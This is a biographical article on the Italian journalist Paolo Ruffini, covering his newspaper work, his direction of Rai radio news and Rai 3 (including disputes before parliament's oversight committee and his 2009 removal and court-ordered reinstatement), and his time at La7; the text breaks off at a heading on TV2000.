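# Paolo Ruffini's career, from Italian newspapers and broadcasting to head of Vatican communications

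## Newspapers and radio, 1978 to 2002

Paolo Ruffini is an Italian journalist and broadcasting executive who headed the Vatican's communications department from 2018 to 2026. He started as a newspaper reporter in Naples in the late 1970s, moved to political journalism in Rome, and in 1996 joined Rai, Italy's state-owned public broadcaster. There he directed the radio news, then the network Radio 1 as well, and from 2002 the television channel Rai 3. Rai removed him from the channel in 2009, and a labour judge ordered his reinstatement. He left in 2011 for the private channel La7, and in 2014 took over TV2000, the Italian bishops' television station. In July 2018 Pope Francis made him prefect, or head, of the Dicastery for Communication, a department of the Roman Curia, the central administration through which the pope governs the Catholic Church. Ruffini was the first layperson (a Catholic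 who is not ordained) to head a department of that rank. He left the post at the end of October 2026, aged 70, and Montserrat Alvarado succeeded him on 1 November.

Ruffini comes from Palermo, in Sicily. *Pope names new Prefect for Dicastery for Communication* (Vatican News, 2018) gives his date of birth as 4 October 1956 and lists a law degree from La Sapienza University in Rome. One agency report gives his birth year as 1959, which is probably a mistake, since he would then have been working in a newsroom at 18 or 19. His father, Attilio Ruffini, was a Christian Democrat minister, and his great-uncle Ernesto Ruffini was a cardinal and archbishop of Palermo. The Christian Democrats, a centrist Catholic party, were in every Italian government from 1945 until 1994, so political reporters already knew the family name when he became a journalist.

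### Il Mattino and Il Messaggero

The fullest record of Ruffini's newspaper years is Luiss' *Paolo Ruffini*, a profile from the journalism school of a private university in Rome. It is essentially a curriculum vitae, reliable enough for posts and dates but less so for praise. According to the profile, he started in 1978 as a reporter covering local news for Il Mattino, the main daily in Naples. Vatican News dates his time at the paper from 1979, the year he became a professional journalist. In Italy, reporters gain that legal status by passing an exam after a period of training, so the two dates may mark his first work and his registration.

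In 1980 Il Mattino moved him to its Rome office and began sending him out on national stories, including three of the largest of the period. That August a neo-fascist bomb killed 85 people at Bologna railway station. In November an earthquake killed nearly 3,000 in Irpinia, the hill country east of Naples. In December 1981 the Red Brigades, a far-left armed group, kidnapped the American general James Dozier from his flat in Verona, and Italian police freed him six weeks later.

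Ruffini joined the political desk of Il Messaggero, Rome's leading daily, in 1986. Its journalists were used to fighting their owner, the chemicals group Montedison. Two years earlier, l'Unità (1984) reported, the newsroom had voted 75 to 14, with 7 abstentions, for a document accusing the company of breaking its agreements with the staff. The journalists believed that Montedison wanted to make the paper support the Socialists. L'Unità was the Communist Party's daily and unfriendly to the Socialists, but the vote count is hard to dispute.

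According to Luiss, he became a political correspondent in 1989 and a commentator on domestic politics in 1990. In 1994 the editor, Giulio Anselmi, chose him as the paper's in-house political commentator. Under the old party system, governments fell often but the same parties formed the next one, and commentators needed specialist knowledge to explain each day what one faction leader's remark meant for another. That system collapsed between 1992 and 1994. Magistrates in Milan uncovered bribes that funded the governing parties, voters deserted them, and the Christian Democrats dissolved. A new electoral law pushed the remaining parties into two rival blocs, and in March 1994 Silvio Berlusconi, the owner of Italy's largest private television group, won the general election with a party only months old. Political commentators in those two years had to work out which parties and leaders mattered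 before they could explain what they were doing. Ruffini was also vice-president of the Parliamentary Press Association, which represents journalists who cover parliament, from 1993 to 1996.

Ruffini became deputy editor of Il Messaggero in 1996, backed by what Luiss describes as a very large majority in a newsroom vote. At Italian papers the publisher makes such appointments and the vote is a test of confidence, but it mattered in this newsroom because of its history. He left for Rai in November, after only a few months in the job.

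### How Rai is governed

Every later dispute over Ruffini's posts at Rai was about who had the power to give or take them. In the 1990s the presidents of the two houses of parliament appointed Rai's five-member board. L'Unità (1996) described the steps that followed when a new board took office that July. The board chose a president from among its members, and the writer Enzo Siciliano was expected to get the post. The appointment of a director general, who manages the company day to day, had to wait for a shareholders' meeting, which by law could take place no sooner than fifteen days after the official gazette published the board's appointment. The board and the director general then decided together who would run the channels and who would edit the news.

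New boards used this power quickly. By mid-August 1996 Siciliano and his director general, Franco Iseppi, had replaced several directors and were looking for other jobs for them. According to L'Unità's *Chi è il nuovo direttore della rete regionale Rai* (1996), one of them was Claudio Angelini, who had directed the radio bulletins until the week before and would probably become a correspondent in New York.

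The vigilance committee, drawn from both houses of parliament, sets guidelines for Rai and oversees it. It summons directors to answer questions, and its guidelines cover even quite small matters of programming. In March 2003, for example, it indicated that Rai should reserve live coverage for official and state occasions and cover party or union demonstrations through ordinary reporting. Within a month, l'Unità (2003) reported, Rai's board had unanimously adopted a rule along those lines.

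The committee could also put pressure on a board without dismissing it. In November 1997 it passed a critical resolution after the governing majority split and the Greens and the far-left Rifondazione voted with the centre-right opposition. L'Unità (1997) reported that the centre-right treated the resolution as a vote of no confidence and demanded that the board resign, while the Greens and Rifondazione wanted to wait for Rai's reply. Siciliano was still in office two months later. By then the Greens wanted him out, and Giovanna Melandri of the Democratic Party of the Left, the largest party in the government, was calling for a law to change how Rai's leaders were appointed, according to l'Unità's *I Verdi per la sfiducia ai vertici Rai* (1998).

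None of these written rules mentions lottizzazione, the custom of dividing Rai's senior posts among political parties. In its classic form, in the 1980s, the custom gave Rai 1 to the Christian Democrats, Rai 2 to the Socialists and Rai 3 to the Communists. It continued after those parties collapsed. In June 1998, under a new president, Roberto Zaccaria, and a new director general, Pierluigi Celli, the board prepared another round of appointments, which l'Unità's *Rai, Borrelli al Tg1 Nuccio Fava al Tg3* (1998) described in openly partisan terms. The editorship of Tg1, Rai 1's news bulletin, had always gone to a man from the Catholic camp, but this time it was going to Giulio Borrelli, whom the paper placed on the side of the governing majority. To balance his appointment, the board was considering three deputies, one each for the right-wing Alleanza Nazionale, Berlusconi's Forza Italia and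 the Popolari, the main heirs of the Christian Democrats.

Ruffini appears in the same article with no party beside his name. The paper reported that he had managed to keep radio news because his work there was well under way, and that he would have been sorry to give it up even for a bigger job. This is some evidence that he did not owe the post to one patron, since the board and director general who had hired him were gone and their successors kept him. It is not proof, because L'Unità was close to the largest party in the government and a reporter may leave out a party label for many reasons.

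The argument over labels continued at a later vigilance committee hearing. Blitz Quotidiano reported that Augusto Minzolini, a former editor of Tg1, told Luigi Gubitosi, then the director general, that Gubitosi's own appointment was also a product of the politics of its time.

### Radio news and Radio 1

In November 1996 Ruffini became director of the Giornale Radio, the newsroom that makes the bulletins for Rai's three national radio networks. He was not in charge of the rest of the schedule. Two months later, a different director, Stefano Gigotti, answered for radio programmes at the vigilance committee's hearing on political balance (Commissione di Vigilanza Rai, *Audizione contestuale dei direttori di RAIUNO, RAIDUE, RAITRE e dei programmi radio*, 1997). From 1998 Ruffini also ran Gr Parlamento, a channel devoted to the work of parliament.

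The larger change came in 1999, when the board decided to give each network a clearer character: news and music on Radio 1, entertainment on Radio 2, and culture on Radio 3. In March it put Ruffini and his newsroom of 196 journalists in charge of converting Radio 1, and from July he directed the network as well as the news. A month before the launch he explained the plan to Adriana Terzo of l'Unità, in *La mia radio all news* (1999). Until then Radio 1 had run separate programmes at fixed hours, with bulletins and advertisements between them. The new schedule would be continuous, constantly updated news with long stretches of music. He hoped it would keep listeners who wanted information or relaxation, as well as sports followers. He told Terzo that Rai had had the idea for years before he arrived.

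Most of the existing programmes were to be cancelled, though a few well-known ones would stay, including the discussion programmes *Radio anch'io* and *Zapping*. Terzo put the saving at almost eight billion lire, or roughly four million euros. Terzo also asked about reported clashes with Giancarlo Santalmassi, who ran Radio 2 and Radio 3 and was waiting to learn whether he would keep them. Ruffini called their relations good, even excellent, and attributed the reports to a normal need to define who was responsible for what. He acknowledged that Rai's radio coverage was sometimes slow and did not always find the right language, and said the radio needed better frequencies and more technical investment.

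Radio 1 kept programmes with their own titles and identities instead of becoming a pure stream. Luiss credits Ruffini with several new ones: *Il baco del millennio* ("The Millennium Bug"), *Baobab*, *Ho perso il trend* ("I've Lost the Trend"), *Con parole mie* ("In My Own Words"), *Music Club* and *Zona Cesarini*, named after the football expression for the last minutes of a match. According to its profile, they combined high ratings with a constant search for quality. The available audience figures cover the whole network, so they cannot confirm high ratings for any one programme.

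Radio 1's audience figures were reasonably good, though they did not grow much. In spring 1999 it had more than eight million listeners a day, slightly fewer than the previous December. When Terzo asked about the dip, Ruffini pointed out that Audiradio, which measured radio audiences, had just changed its method, and that its margin of error ran from 3% to 21% depending on the size of the number. He preferred to talk about the 8 a.m. bulletin, which had risen from 1.5 million listeners in 1996 to about 1.62 million in 1998 and, he believed, 1.68 million in the latest survey. The comparison he gave with RDS, the commercial music station that the press saw as the main threat, was more mixed. In 1998 Radio 1 was narrowly ahead at 10 a.m., behind by about 100,000 listeners at 11 a.m., and well ahead at noon.

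Two years into the new format, Radio 1 still had the largest weekly audience of any Italian station, according to Audiradio's survey for 2000, which the communications regulator, AGCOM, reproduced in its *Relazione annuale sull'attività svolta e sui programmi di lavoro*. In November 2001 l'Unità (2001) reported 8.5 million daily listeners, up 11.4% on the year before. Not all of that rise can be credited to Ruffini, because it came in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September, when people turned to radio for news. Other news stations also gained, and Radio 3, which he did not run, grew by more than 20%. Radio 1's average for the whole of 2001 was a little under eight million, close to its level before he took over.

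Ruffini left for Rai 3 in April 2002. His former network's average audience fell by 100,000 that year to about 7.86 million, then to 7.24 million in the first three months of 2003, 9% below the same period a year earlier. Italian radio as a whole was gaining listeners, and the audience of Radio 24, a private talk and news station, grew by 13%. The network's decline makes his own years look better in retrospect. But Radio 2 and Rai's traffic station Isoradio also had far fewer listeners than a year earlier, so a change of director at one network doesn't explain all of Rai's losses.

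Ruffini was the first to direct both Giornale Radio and Rai Radio Uno. The title of the Commissione di Vigilanza Rai's *Audizione del Direttore del Giornale Radio e Rai Radio Uno* (2023) shows that one person still held both posts more than twenty years later.

In January 2005, when Ruffini appeared before the vigilance committee as director of Rai 3, the left-wing deputy Giuseppe Giulietti raised criticisms that Ruffini's successor as director of radio news had made at an earlier hearing. According to the transcript, Commissione di Vigilanza Rai's *Audizione del Direttore di RAITRE* (2005), Giulietti said that the successor had spoken of many conflicts with Ruffini and had complained that the previous management left privileges untouched. Ruffini replied that he had neither heard nor read the testimony. He said that radio news had once consisted of three separate newsrooms, and that he had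 inherited duplicated roles and responsibilities from that period, which he would not call privileges and which he had reduced. He gave no figures for the reduction, and Giulietti did not say which privileges the successor meant.

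## Director of Rai 3, 2002 to 2011

Ruffini ran Rai 3 from 16 April 2002 until 2011, apart from about six months when Rai had replaced him. It had the smallest budget of Rai's three main channels and the clearest political reputation, which dated from the old division of the channels that had left Rai 3 to the Communists. At a hearing with Ruffini on 28 March 2007, Fabrizio Morri, a centre-left member of the vigilance committee, said that the left-wing opposition, with about 35% of the vote, had found its subjects and values missing from the other two channels, and that Rai 3 made room for them. According to the transcript, Commissione di vigilanza Rai's *Resoconto stenografico* (2007), Alessio Butti of the right-wing Alleanza Nazionale recalled that Lucia Annunziata, a former president of Rai, had described the channel as more or less contracted out to the left. Ruffini said he did not remember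 the remark and disagreed with it.

As channel director, Ruffini chose and scheduled programmes but had no authority over the news. The Tg3 bulletin, the regional news and the current affairs programme *Primo piano* had their own editors, though politicians regularly complained to him about these programmes.

### Programmes and audiences

Blitz Quotidiano credits Ruffini with launching four programmes that came to define the channel. Giovanni Floris presented *Ballarò*, a political debate with filmed reports that began in 2002 and shares its name with a street market in Palermo. *Che tempo che fa* ("What's the Weather Like") was Fabio Fazio's talk show. Annunziata hosted *In mezz'ora* ("In Half an Hour"), questioning a guest about the week's news, and Serena Dandini hosted *Parla con me* ("Talk to Me"), a satirical talk show. Ruffini also moved two existing programmes from late evening to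 prime time: *Report*, Milena Gabanelli's investigative series, and *Blu notte*, in which the novelist Carlo Lucarelli reconstructed crimes.

Ruffini's superiors rejected or stopped some of his other projects. He offered to air *Il Fatto*, a short commentary programme by the veteran journalist Enzo Biagi, on Rai 3. Rai had dropped it from Rai 1 after Silvio Berlusconi, then prime minister, publicly attacked Biagi. Rai refused the offer, and Biagi did not return to television until April 2007, when he appeared on Rai 3 under a centre-left government. The board also suspended *Raiot*, a satirical programme by Sabina Guzzanti, and the company disciplined Ruffini over it. He told the committee in 2007 that the penalty had been unjust.

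The figures he gave at that hearing were good. In 2006 Rai 3 averaged 10.3% of the television audience in prime time and 9.3% during the day. Its prime-time share had risen by 0.54 percentage points, the largest increase of any national channel. In 2007, up to the hearing, its prime-time share was 10.53%, ahead of Rai 2 at 9.24% and almost level with Italia 1, one of Berlusconi's channels, at 10.64%. Its evening share among graduates was 14%. It also scored highest among the Rai channels on an index of quality and satisfaction based on viewers' opinions, with 82.6% in prime time.

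Ruffini said that Rai 3's whole schedule, including films and sport, cost a third as much as Rai 1's and about half as much as Rai 2's. Morri complained that the committee never got exact figures. Ruffini could not find them among his papers and promised to send them, so the ratios are his own estimate. He said the channel experimented less than some of its admirers wanted because its budget was small. Marco Beltrandi, a member who called Rai 3 his favourite channel, thought it was relying on past successes.

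Ruffini compared the channel to a craftsman's workshop because it made so much of its own material. He wanted it to be both a popular general channel and a free alternative to the specialist satellite channels. He said a director's job was to organise groups of people who worked with a great deal of independence, not to tell them off and censor them like a schoolmaster. He knew in advance who the guests on some programmes would be, and simply took note. He didn't have to agree with everything on his channel, and he thought pluralism meant being able to broadcast things that others could criticise.

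The centre-right members thought this let him off too easily. The regulator AGCOM had told Rai to correct the balance of guests on *In mezz'ora*. Ruffini pointed out that this was a warning, not a penalty. He admitted a limited imbalance, blamed it on centre-right leaders who had postponed their appearances, and said that later guests had corrected it. He also read out the dates of e-mails inviting Berlusconi to *Che tempo che fa*. Francesco Storace of Alleanza Nazionale replied that if a party's leader declined, the programme could invite another member of the party, and that parliament had 900 members. Ruffini answered that journalists invite people who make news, and that strict equality belonged in party political broadcasts. This defence is reasonable for a single week's choice of guest but weaker for a whole season. By his own list, *In mezz'ora* had interviewed four people from the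 government side that autumn and two from the opposition.

Some of the complaints came from the left. A documentary series by Riccardo Iacona had shown a deputy of the Democratici di Sinistra, the largest left-wing party, as a candidate local people did not want. Morri, from the same side of parliament, worried that such programmes fed a general contempt for politics. Ruffini denied intending this but apologised for the impression that the deputy was to blame.

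### The Mafia investigation of January 2005

The argument over *Report* had begun two years earlier. On Saturday 15 January 2005 it broadcast an investigation into the *pizzo*, the protection money that the Mafia extorts from businesses in Sicily. Salvatore Cuffaro, the president of the Sicilian region and a member of the UDC, a small Catholic party in Berlusconi's coalition, protested. Centre-right members of the vigilance committee then insisted on questioning Ruffini, who appeared on 25 January. (Cuffaro went to prison in 2011 for aiding the Mafia, but nobody at the hearing could know that.)

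Ruffini told the committee that the investigation had been his idea. When he presented Rai 3's schedule in Catania in September 2004, a journalist asked whether Rai had given up investigations like those of the late Joe Marrazzo, a well-known Rai reporter on organised crime. Ruffini promised one and asked Maria Grazia Mazzola, a Tg1 reporter on loan to his channel, to make it for *Report*. She worked on it for about three months. According to the Commissione di vigilanza Rai, 2,235,000 people watched it, and respondents to the satisfaction survey gave it 9.1 out of 10. An opposition senator added that its audience share was 15% in Sicily, compared with 9.5% in Italy as a whole.

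By then the dispute had widened to include a proposed programme of "reparation". The left-wing deputy Giuseppe Giulietti said that Rai's director general, Flavio Cattaneo, had spoken of the need for one. *Corriere della Sera* had reported that Rai 2's *Punto e a capo* would respond to *Report* that Thursday by showing the "lights and shadows" of the south, including the story of Beppe Alfano, a right-wing journalist whom the Mafia murdered in 1993. Alfano's family admired the investigation and objected through their lawyer to anyone using his death against it. The presenter of *Punto e a capo* denied any such plan.

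Nobody at the hearing defended the idea. Claudio Petruccioli, who chaired the committee, argued that if one channel had to make up for another's programme, people would judge the second programme only as a reply to the first, and everyone who worked for Rai would lose some freedom and responsibility. Ruffini agreed with him. Giuseppe Gianni of the UDC said his side had never asked for reparation, and a member from the Northern League, also in the governing coalition, said the best reparation was to keep improving the programmes.

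Ruffini's general defence was that the Mafia, not reporting on it, harmed Sicily. He quoted Paolo Borsellino, the Sicilian magistrate killed by a Mafia bomb in 1992, who had urged people to talk about the Mafia on radio, on television and in newspapers. But most of his critics said they did not object to investigations of the Mafia, and their better arguments were about how *Report* worked.

Gianni produced a letter from Andrea Bulgarella, a businessman whom Mazzola had interviewed on 8 November. In the letter, written two weeks after the interview, Bulgarella forbade its use without his permission, but *Report* broadcast it anyway. Gianni added that the programme had requested the interview for one purpose and used it for another. Ruffini replied that Mazzola had asked several businessmen about a concrete company that the state had confiscated from the Mafia. Its sales had halved because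 local builders stopped buying from it. Bulgarella had received the crew in his office and answered the questions, and the channel judged that viewers needed to hear his answers. Ruffini cited a 1999 ruling by Italy's highest court that leaving out an interview could amount to censorship, and invited Bulgarella to sue. This is a strong answer to the withdrawn consent. The committee had only Gianni's word against Ruffini's on the accusation of a false pretext.

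Butti said a *Report* journalist had come to ask him about the law on casinos, because his constituency included Campione d'Italia, an Italian town inside Switzerland that has one. He said the journalist asked one technical question and then a string of loaded ones. Butti had the camera switched off and spent 45 minutes showing the journalist documents that he said proved the information false. He feared that investigative journalism would become a court without appeal if somebody gave reporters wrong information. Ruffini said that he knew nothing about the case and would look into it, and that investigations work by forming hypotheses and trying to disprove them.

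Butti returned to the subject at the 2007 hearing. He said that *Report* had gone after the mayor of Campione over his legal troubles and that the mayor had just been cleared. He asked whether the programme would now tell its viewers. Ruffini promised to check with Gabanelli whether there was anything to update. Butti had asked about a remedy for people damaged by an investigation, but in two hearings Ruffini offered none beyond the ordinary rules on corrections and libel.

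Other members questioned the programme's fairness. Giorgio Lainati of Forza Italia asked whether *Report* had requested an interview with Cuffaro. Ruffini did not answer directly but said that Cuffaro had refused to appear on *Ballarò* that same evening. As evidence of the investigation's impartiality, he cited another survey result, 8.6 out of 10 for objectivity. The score came from people who had chosen to watch, so it is weak evidence that the programme treated its targets fairly. But the critics had demanded a hearing without naming one false statement in the broadcast, as the left-wing deputy Gloria Buffo noted. A Forza Italia senator asked who had commissioned the report, and whether it was "the party". Ruffini replied that he had commissioned it, as director of Rai 3, and that the suggestion of a plot to throw mud at Sicily made him indignant.

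### Removal and reinstatement

Berlusconi returned to power in 2008, and Rai began a new round of appointments in 2009. Politicians discussed the appointments at the prime minister's home. Decisions on Rai 3 and Tg3 remained on hold over the summer. In early November, Blitz Quotidiano reported, Rai's director general, Mauro Masi, telephoned Ruffini and told him to prepare to leave. On 25 November the board accepted Masi's proposal and appointed Antonio Di Bella, a former editor of Tg3, director of the channel.

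The board thanked Ruffini for his work and raised the possibility that he would run Rai Digit, a planned group of digital channels. Three months later he still had no post. In February 2010 he sued to annul the board's decision and get his job back. In a statement that Blitz Quotidiano reported, he said nobody had ever given him a business reason for his removal, and that he had since learned Rai Digit conflicted with the company's industrial plan.

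On 27 April the board voted five to three, with one abstention, to make Ruffini director of Rai Premium, a new unit that would coordinate two digital channels, and, from the end of May, of Rai Educational. Rai Educational's director, Giovanni Minoli, was retiring, but at the same meeting the board put him in charge of programmes for the 150th anniversary of Italian unification. He was to take the best-known educational programmes and about twenty key staff with him. Ruffini learned of his own appointment from the news agencies. According to Blitz Quotidiano, he told reporters that it settled neither the demotion nor the political discrimination. Rai's chairman, Paolo Garimberti, who had voted for the change of director in November, voted against the appointment because the company had not kept its promise.

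A labour judge in Rome ruled for Ruffini on 28 May. L'Unità dated the order 20 May, but 28 May fits better with the interviews he gave about it at the start of June. Blitz Quotidiano quoted the central finding that the board's decision did not appear to stem from any real need to reorganise the business and had a clearly discriminatory, and therefore unlawful, motive. The judge also found that Rai had demoted him, which in Italian labour law means unlawfully giving an employee lesser duties, and that the harm was irreparable. Italian judges can issue an urgent order like this one before a full trial if the claim looks well founded and delay would do damage that a later judgment could not undo.

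Rai filed a 95-page challenge. On 8 June, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Ruffini but reserved its position until the challenge was decided. A panel of judges rejected the challenge on 20 July. Ruffini remarked that first one judge and then several had told Rai the same thing.

Neither ruling was a final judgment. His lawyers had begun an ordinary trial to confirm the reinstatement and possibly win damages. As of August 2011, a hearing was scheduled for that December. It is unclear whether the trial reached a verdict, so the finding of discrimination rests on the two rulings from the urgent proceedings.

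Other people at Rai noticed the result. The day after the second ruling, l'Unità reported that a former London correspondent had gone to court, that Di Bella's lawyer had written to demand a suitable post, and that the threat of another lawsuit had blocked a change of director at Rai 2. A few years later, the same court ordered Rai to give Mauro Mazza, the former director of Rai 1, his old job or an equivalent one. Blitz Quotidiano compared his case with Ruffini's.

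### Why Rai removed him

According to Blitz Quotidiano, Masi told the vigilance committee that there had been no removal, only a normal rotation of managers, and that the order had no basis in fact or law. A company may change a channel director after seven years, but a manager in a normal rotation moves to another job, and Ruffini spent five months without one. Garimberti, whom the centre-left had backed for chairman, also called the change a "company decision" and said that people could believe that or not. He gave no business reason for it, and his vote in April suggests that he was unhappy with how Masi carried it out.

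Ruffini maintained from the start that his offence was creating and protecting *Ballarò*, *Che tempo che fa* and *Parla con me*, programmes that Berlusconi disliked. Outside the court order, the best evidence for a political motive comes from telephone calls that prosecutors in Trani, in southern Italy, had tapped. In one of them, according to l'Unità, Masi boasted that he had satisfied Berlusconi and said that "we've removed Ruffini too". That is very hard to reconcile with a normal rotation. However, the newspaper was hostile to Berlusconi, and it printed only those few words and did not name the other speaker.

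*Il Giornale*, a daily controlled by Berlusconi's brother, also put blame on Ruffini's own side. It argued that factions of the Democratic Party, the main opposition party, had settled the matter among themselves. Under lottizzazione, the opposition chose the director of Rai 3. The party's outgoing leader, Dario Franceschini, wanted to keep Ruffini, who came from the Catholic wing. The allies of Massimo D'Alema, a former Communist, did not, and their candidate, Pier Luigi Bersani, had just won the leadership. *Il Giornale* had an obvious interest in clearing the prime minister, and several leading Democrats, including the party's new president, Rosy Bindi, defended Ruffini in public. But Bersani kept quiet, and the timing fits the newspaper's account. The two explanations are compatible. Berlusconi's dislike of the programmes would explain why Masi wanted a change, and the Democrats' divisions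 why the opposition did so little to prevent it.

Blitz Quotidiano raised a different objection, arguing that Ruffini was capable but owed Rai 3 to manoeuvres inside the Democratic Party, and that someone who accepts a political appointment cannot complain about losing it for political reasons. Ruffini could not have owed his 2002 appointment to the Democratic Party, which was founded in 2007, although one of the parties that formed it, the Catholic-influenced Margherita, already existed. The broader point somewhat weakens any portrayal of Ruffini as an outsider to the system. It fails as a legal argument, because labour law protects employees from discrimination and demotion however they got the job. It would also leave every director at Rai dependent on the goodwill of the parties, which was Ruffini's complaint.

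### The last year at Rai

The conflicts resumed soon after his return. In 2010 Berlusconi telephoned *Ballarò* live on air to argue with Floris. That November Fazio and Roberto Saviano, who wrote a best-selling book on the Naples Mafia, presented *Vieni via con me* ("Come Away with Me"), which drew some of the largest audiences in the channel's history. Fazio later complained of the obstacles Rai had put in its way. By July 2011 the renewal of Gabanelli's contract was held up over whether Rai would keep paying her legal costs when people sued *Report*. Lombardo (2011), in *La Lega si è presa anche RaiDue*, described legal cover as an obstacle Rai was using to delay the renewal.

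Ruffini also fell out with one of his presenters, Annunziata, who announced that she was leaving and spoke of "small mafias" in the channel. He defended the time slot of *In mezz'ora* and told *la Repubblica* that her programmes cost about twice the channel's average per hour, Blitz Quotidiano reported. They made peace in early July at a meeting in her home.

News that Ruffini was leaving came on 5 August 2011, after his third meeting in three days with Lorenza Lei, who had succeeded Masi as director general. La7, a private channel, had offered him the job of director from October. According to Blitz Quotidiano, he left mainly because of the prospect that Rai would move him to another post, though years of daily battles may also have contributed. He had stayed through the crucial stages of his main presenters' contract renewals. Floris and Fazio appealed to Rai that morning to keep him, and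 Floris called it absurd to hand him to a competitor.

Lei said that she had not pushed him out, that she had done everything to keep him, and that politics had nothing to do with it. According to Blitz Quotidiano, she pointed out that all his programmes were in the schedule. Nino Rizzo Nervo, a board member close to the opposition, said the company had done nothing. He told Blitz Quotidiano that keeping Ruffini would have been very simple, because Lei only had to say that she would support his work. He added that the Trani wiretaps had already revealed who was behind the affair.

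Lei was right that most of the programmes survived, but two days before the announcement Ruffini was still negotiating changes to *Parla con me* so that it could go on air. She also confirmed that she was planning a reorganisation, but denied that she had discussed appointments. If she had meant to keep Ruffini at Rai 3, she could have told him, and nobody, including Lei, claimed that she had done so. Rizzo Nervo's stronger charge, that the people who wanted Ruffini out in 2009 had now succeeded, is plausible but unproven, because the wiretaps dated from before Lei's time in charge. The board then appointed Di Bella to run Rai 3 for the second time. Blitz Quotidiano reported that the opposition's board members voted for him and that the majority could have blocked the appointment but let it through.

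## La7, TV2000 and the papal appointment, 2011 to 2018

### La7 under Telecom Italia

After leaving Rai, Ruffini joined La7, Italy's seventh national channel, after Rai's three and the three owned by Berlusconi's company Mediaset. New owners linked to the telephone company Telecom Italia had renamed it from Telemontecarlo in 2001, hoping to build a "third pole" of free television around it. By 2013 l'Unità was calling that hope an illusion. The channel was costing the group about €100 million a year, and its average audience share in 2012 was below 4%. But it had a strong reputation for news and political discussion. Enrico Mentana, formerly a leading newsreader on Berlusconi's channels, had directed its bulletins since 2010.

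Ruffini started on 10 October 2011. In an interview with the monthly *Tivù*, reported by Blitz Quotidiano, he promised no revolution and said that a director who arrives intending to change everything is not a good director. He did not want to recreate Rai 3, because he thought each channel should keep and develop its own identity. He planned more news, intelligent entertainment and a clearer character for the schedule as a whole. He would now be competing against programmes he had chosen himself, and said he would have to learn from footballers and coaches who change teams.

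La7 had arranged much of his first season before he arrived. Blitz Quotidiano reported that summer that the channel had secured Fabio Fazio and Roberto Saviano, the presenters of *Vieni via con me*, and given Myrta Merlino a morning programme on the economy. La7 was also negotiating with Michele Santoro, whose political talk show *Annozero* had just ended on Rai 2. Advertising revenue had grown by 32% in the first half of the year.

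In November Ruffini welcomed Serena Dandini to La7 after Rai's board rejected her contract for *Parla con me*. She was to present a satirical show on Saturday evenings, which he described to the news agency ANSA as an alternative to the traditional entertainment on the larger channels. *Blitz Quotidiano* reported him as saying that satire was now practically only on La7. Fazio and Saviano's new programme, *Quello che (non) ho* ("What I Have (Not) Got"), began on 14 May 2012, live from a former railway works in Turin. Santoro's *Servizio Pubblico* ("Public Service") followed in October. La7 therefore came to look somewhat like Ruffini's Rai 3, though Rai's quarrels with its presenters contributed as much to this as he did.

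### Urbano Cairo's purchase

On 4 March 2013 Telecom Italia's media company agreed to sell La7 for €1 million to Urbano Cairo, a magazine publisher who had once been Berlusconi's assistant and whose company already sold the channel's advertising. Telecom was in effect paying him to take over the losses. According to Cairo Communication's *agreement for the acquisition of the entire share capital of La7 S.r.l* (2013), the seller would hand over the channel with at least €88 million in net cash, and Cairo would not resell it for 24 months.

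Cairo said he shared La7's editorial line and would keep it. ANSA's *Cairo says La7 will keep independence* (2013) reported that he also ruled out bringing in partners, because with too many people involved, everyone wants a say. He took much the same approach inside the channel. In July, a La7 press release (2013) announced in Cairo's own name that he had hired Gianluigi Paragone for a prime-time programme, and Paragone thanked Cairo for betting on him. Hiring prime-time presenters had been a large part of Ruffini's job at Rai 3.

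Several presenters left that summer. According to Blitz Quotidiano, Gad Lerner, who had been at La7 since its launch, wrote on his blog that he no longer felt at home there and that the new editorial choices were legitimate but far from his own view. Ruffini was also rumoured to be considering his future. *Il Fatto Quotidiano*, a daily critical of Berlusconi, argued in an analysis summarised by Blitz Quotidiano that Cairo would cut costs rather than invest in programmes to raise revenue, so that Telecom's money lasted until he was free to sell.

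### The audience of 2013

La7 averaged 3.85% of the audience in 2013, 11% more than in 2012, and its prime-time share rose by over a fifth to 4.83%. These figures come from Cairo Communication, which had an interest in presenting them well. The television website dtti.it called 3.85% a record but said it only equalled the channel's 2011 result. Most of 2011 was over when Ruffini arrived. The share fell to about 3.5% in 2012, his first full year, and recovered in 2013. Some of the programmes that failed in between, including those of Benedetta Parodi and the comedian Geppi Cucciari, were in the schedule he inherited.

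The recovery began before Cairo took control at the end of April. Blitz Quotidiano reported that La7's audience in the first quarter of 2013 was up 24.1% on a year earlier, and 52.5% in prime time. If the whole year was up 11%, growth over the other nine months must have been roughly 7%, so it is hard to credit the new owner with most of the rise. But Italy held a general election in February, and a channel full of political talk shows would have gained from that under almost any director. On 10 January, when Berlusconi was Santoro's guest, *Servizio Pubblico* drew 8.7 million viewers and a 33.59% share. The talk show *Coffee Break* had its best day on 22 April, when Giorgio Napolitano was sworn in for a second term as president.

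Mentana's 8 p.m. bulletin, which was his work rather than Ruffini's, averaged a 7.22% audience share, nearly twice the channel's overall share, and helped the programmes around it. Santoro averaged 13% and the comedian Maurizio Crozza 10.5%.

Ruffini's best claim to credit is probably the morning schedule, where the audience share between 9 a.m. and noon rose from 3.13% to 4.45%. Merlino's *L'aria che tira* ("The Way the Wind Blows") more than doubled its audience. La7 had hired her before he came, but keeping the programme going through a weak first year and building the morning around it was the channel director's job. He seems to deserve some credit for the recovery, though less than one might infer from the 11%.

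### Why he left La7

Cairo's cost cuts quickly improved La7's finances, which left him little reason to pay for a director's new ideas. In his first eight months La7 made an operating profit of €3.7 million before depreciation, against a loss of €50 million in the same period of 2012, according to figures from *Il Fatto Quotidiano* that Blitz Quotidiano reproduced. In early 2014 advertising revenue rose by 5%, although all the main programmes had lost between 10% and 20% of their viewers.

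Ruffini left at the beginning of May 2014. Cairo did not replace him, and the existing scheduling office took over his duties from the following Monday. Blitz Quotidiano noted that he had recently seemed to have little say in the changes the new owner was making to the schedule. This is an observer's impression, not Ruffini's own explanation, but the decision to leave the post empty also suggests that he had not been deciding very much.

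That summer, Cairo hired Giovanni Floris, the presenter of *Ballarò*, for a reported €4 million over three years. Only Cairo, Floris and his agent, Beppe Caschetto, took part in the talks, and Mentana learned of them from the newspapers. Caschetto also represented Santoro, Crozza and most of La7's other evening presenters, and *Il Fatto Quotidiano* said he had been the channel's "shadow director" since Ruffini left.

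La7's audience share was 3.6% in the first quarter of 2014 and 3.25% over the whole year, according to Cairo Communication's *Annual financial report at 31 December 2014* and its earlier quarterly results. The decline had started while Ruffini was still there, and 2013 was an unusually good year for political television, so the fall after he left is only weak evidence that his departure hurt the channel's ratings.

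### TV2000 and InBlu

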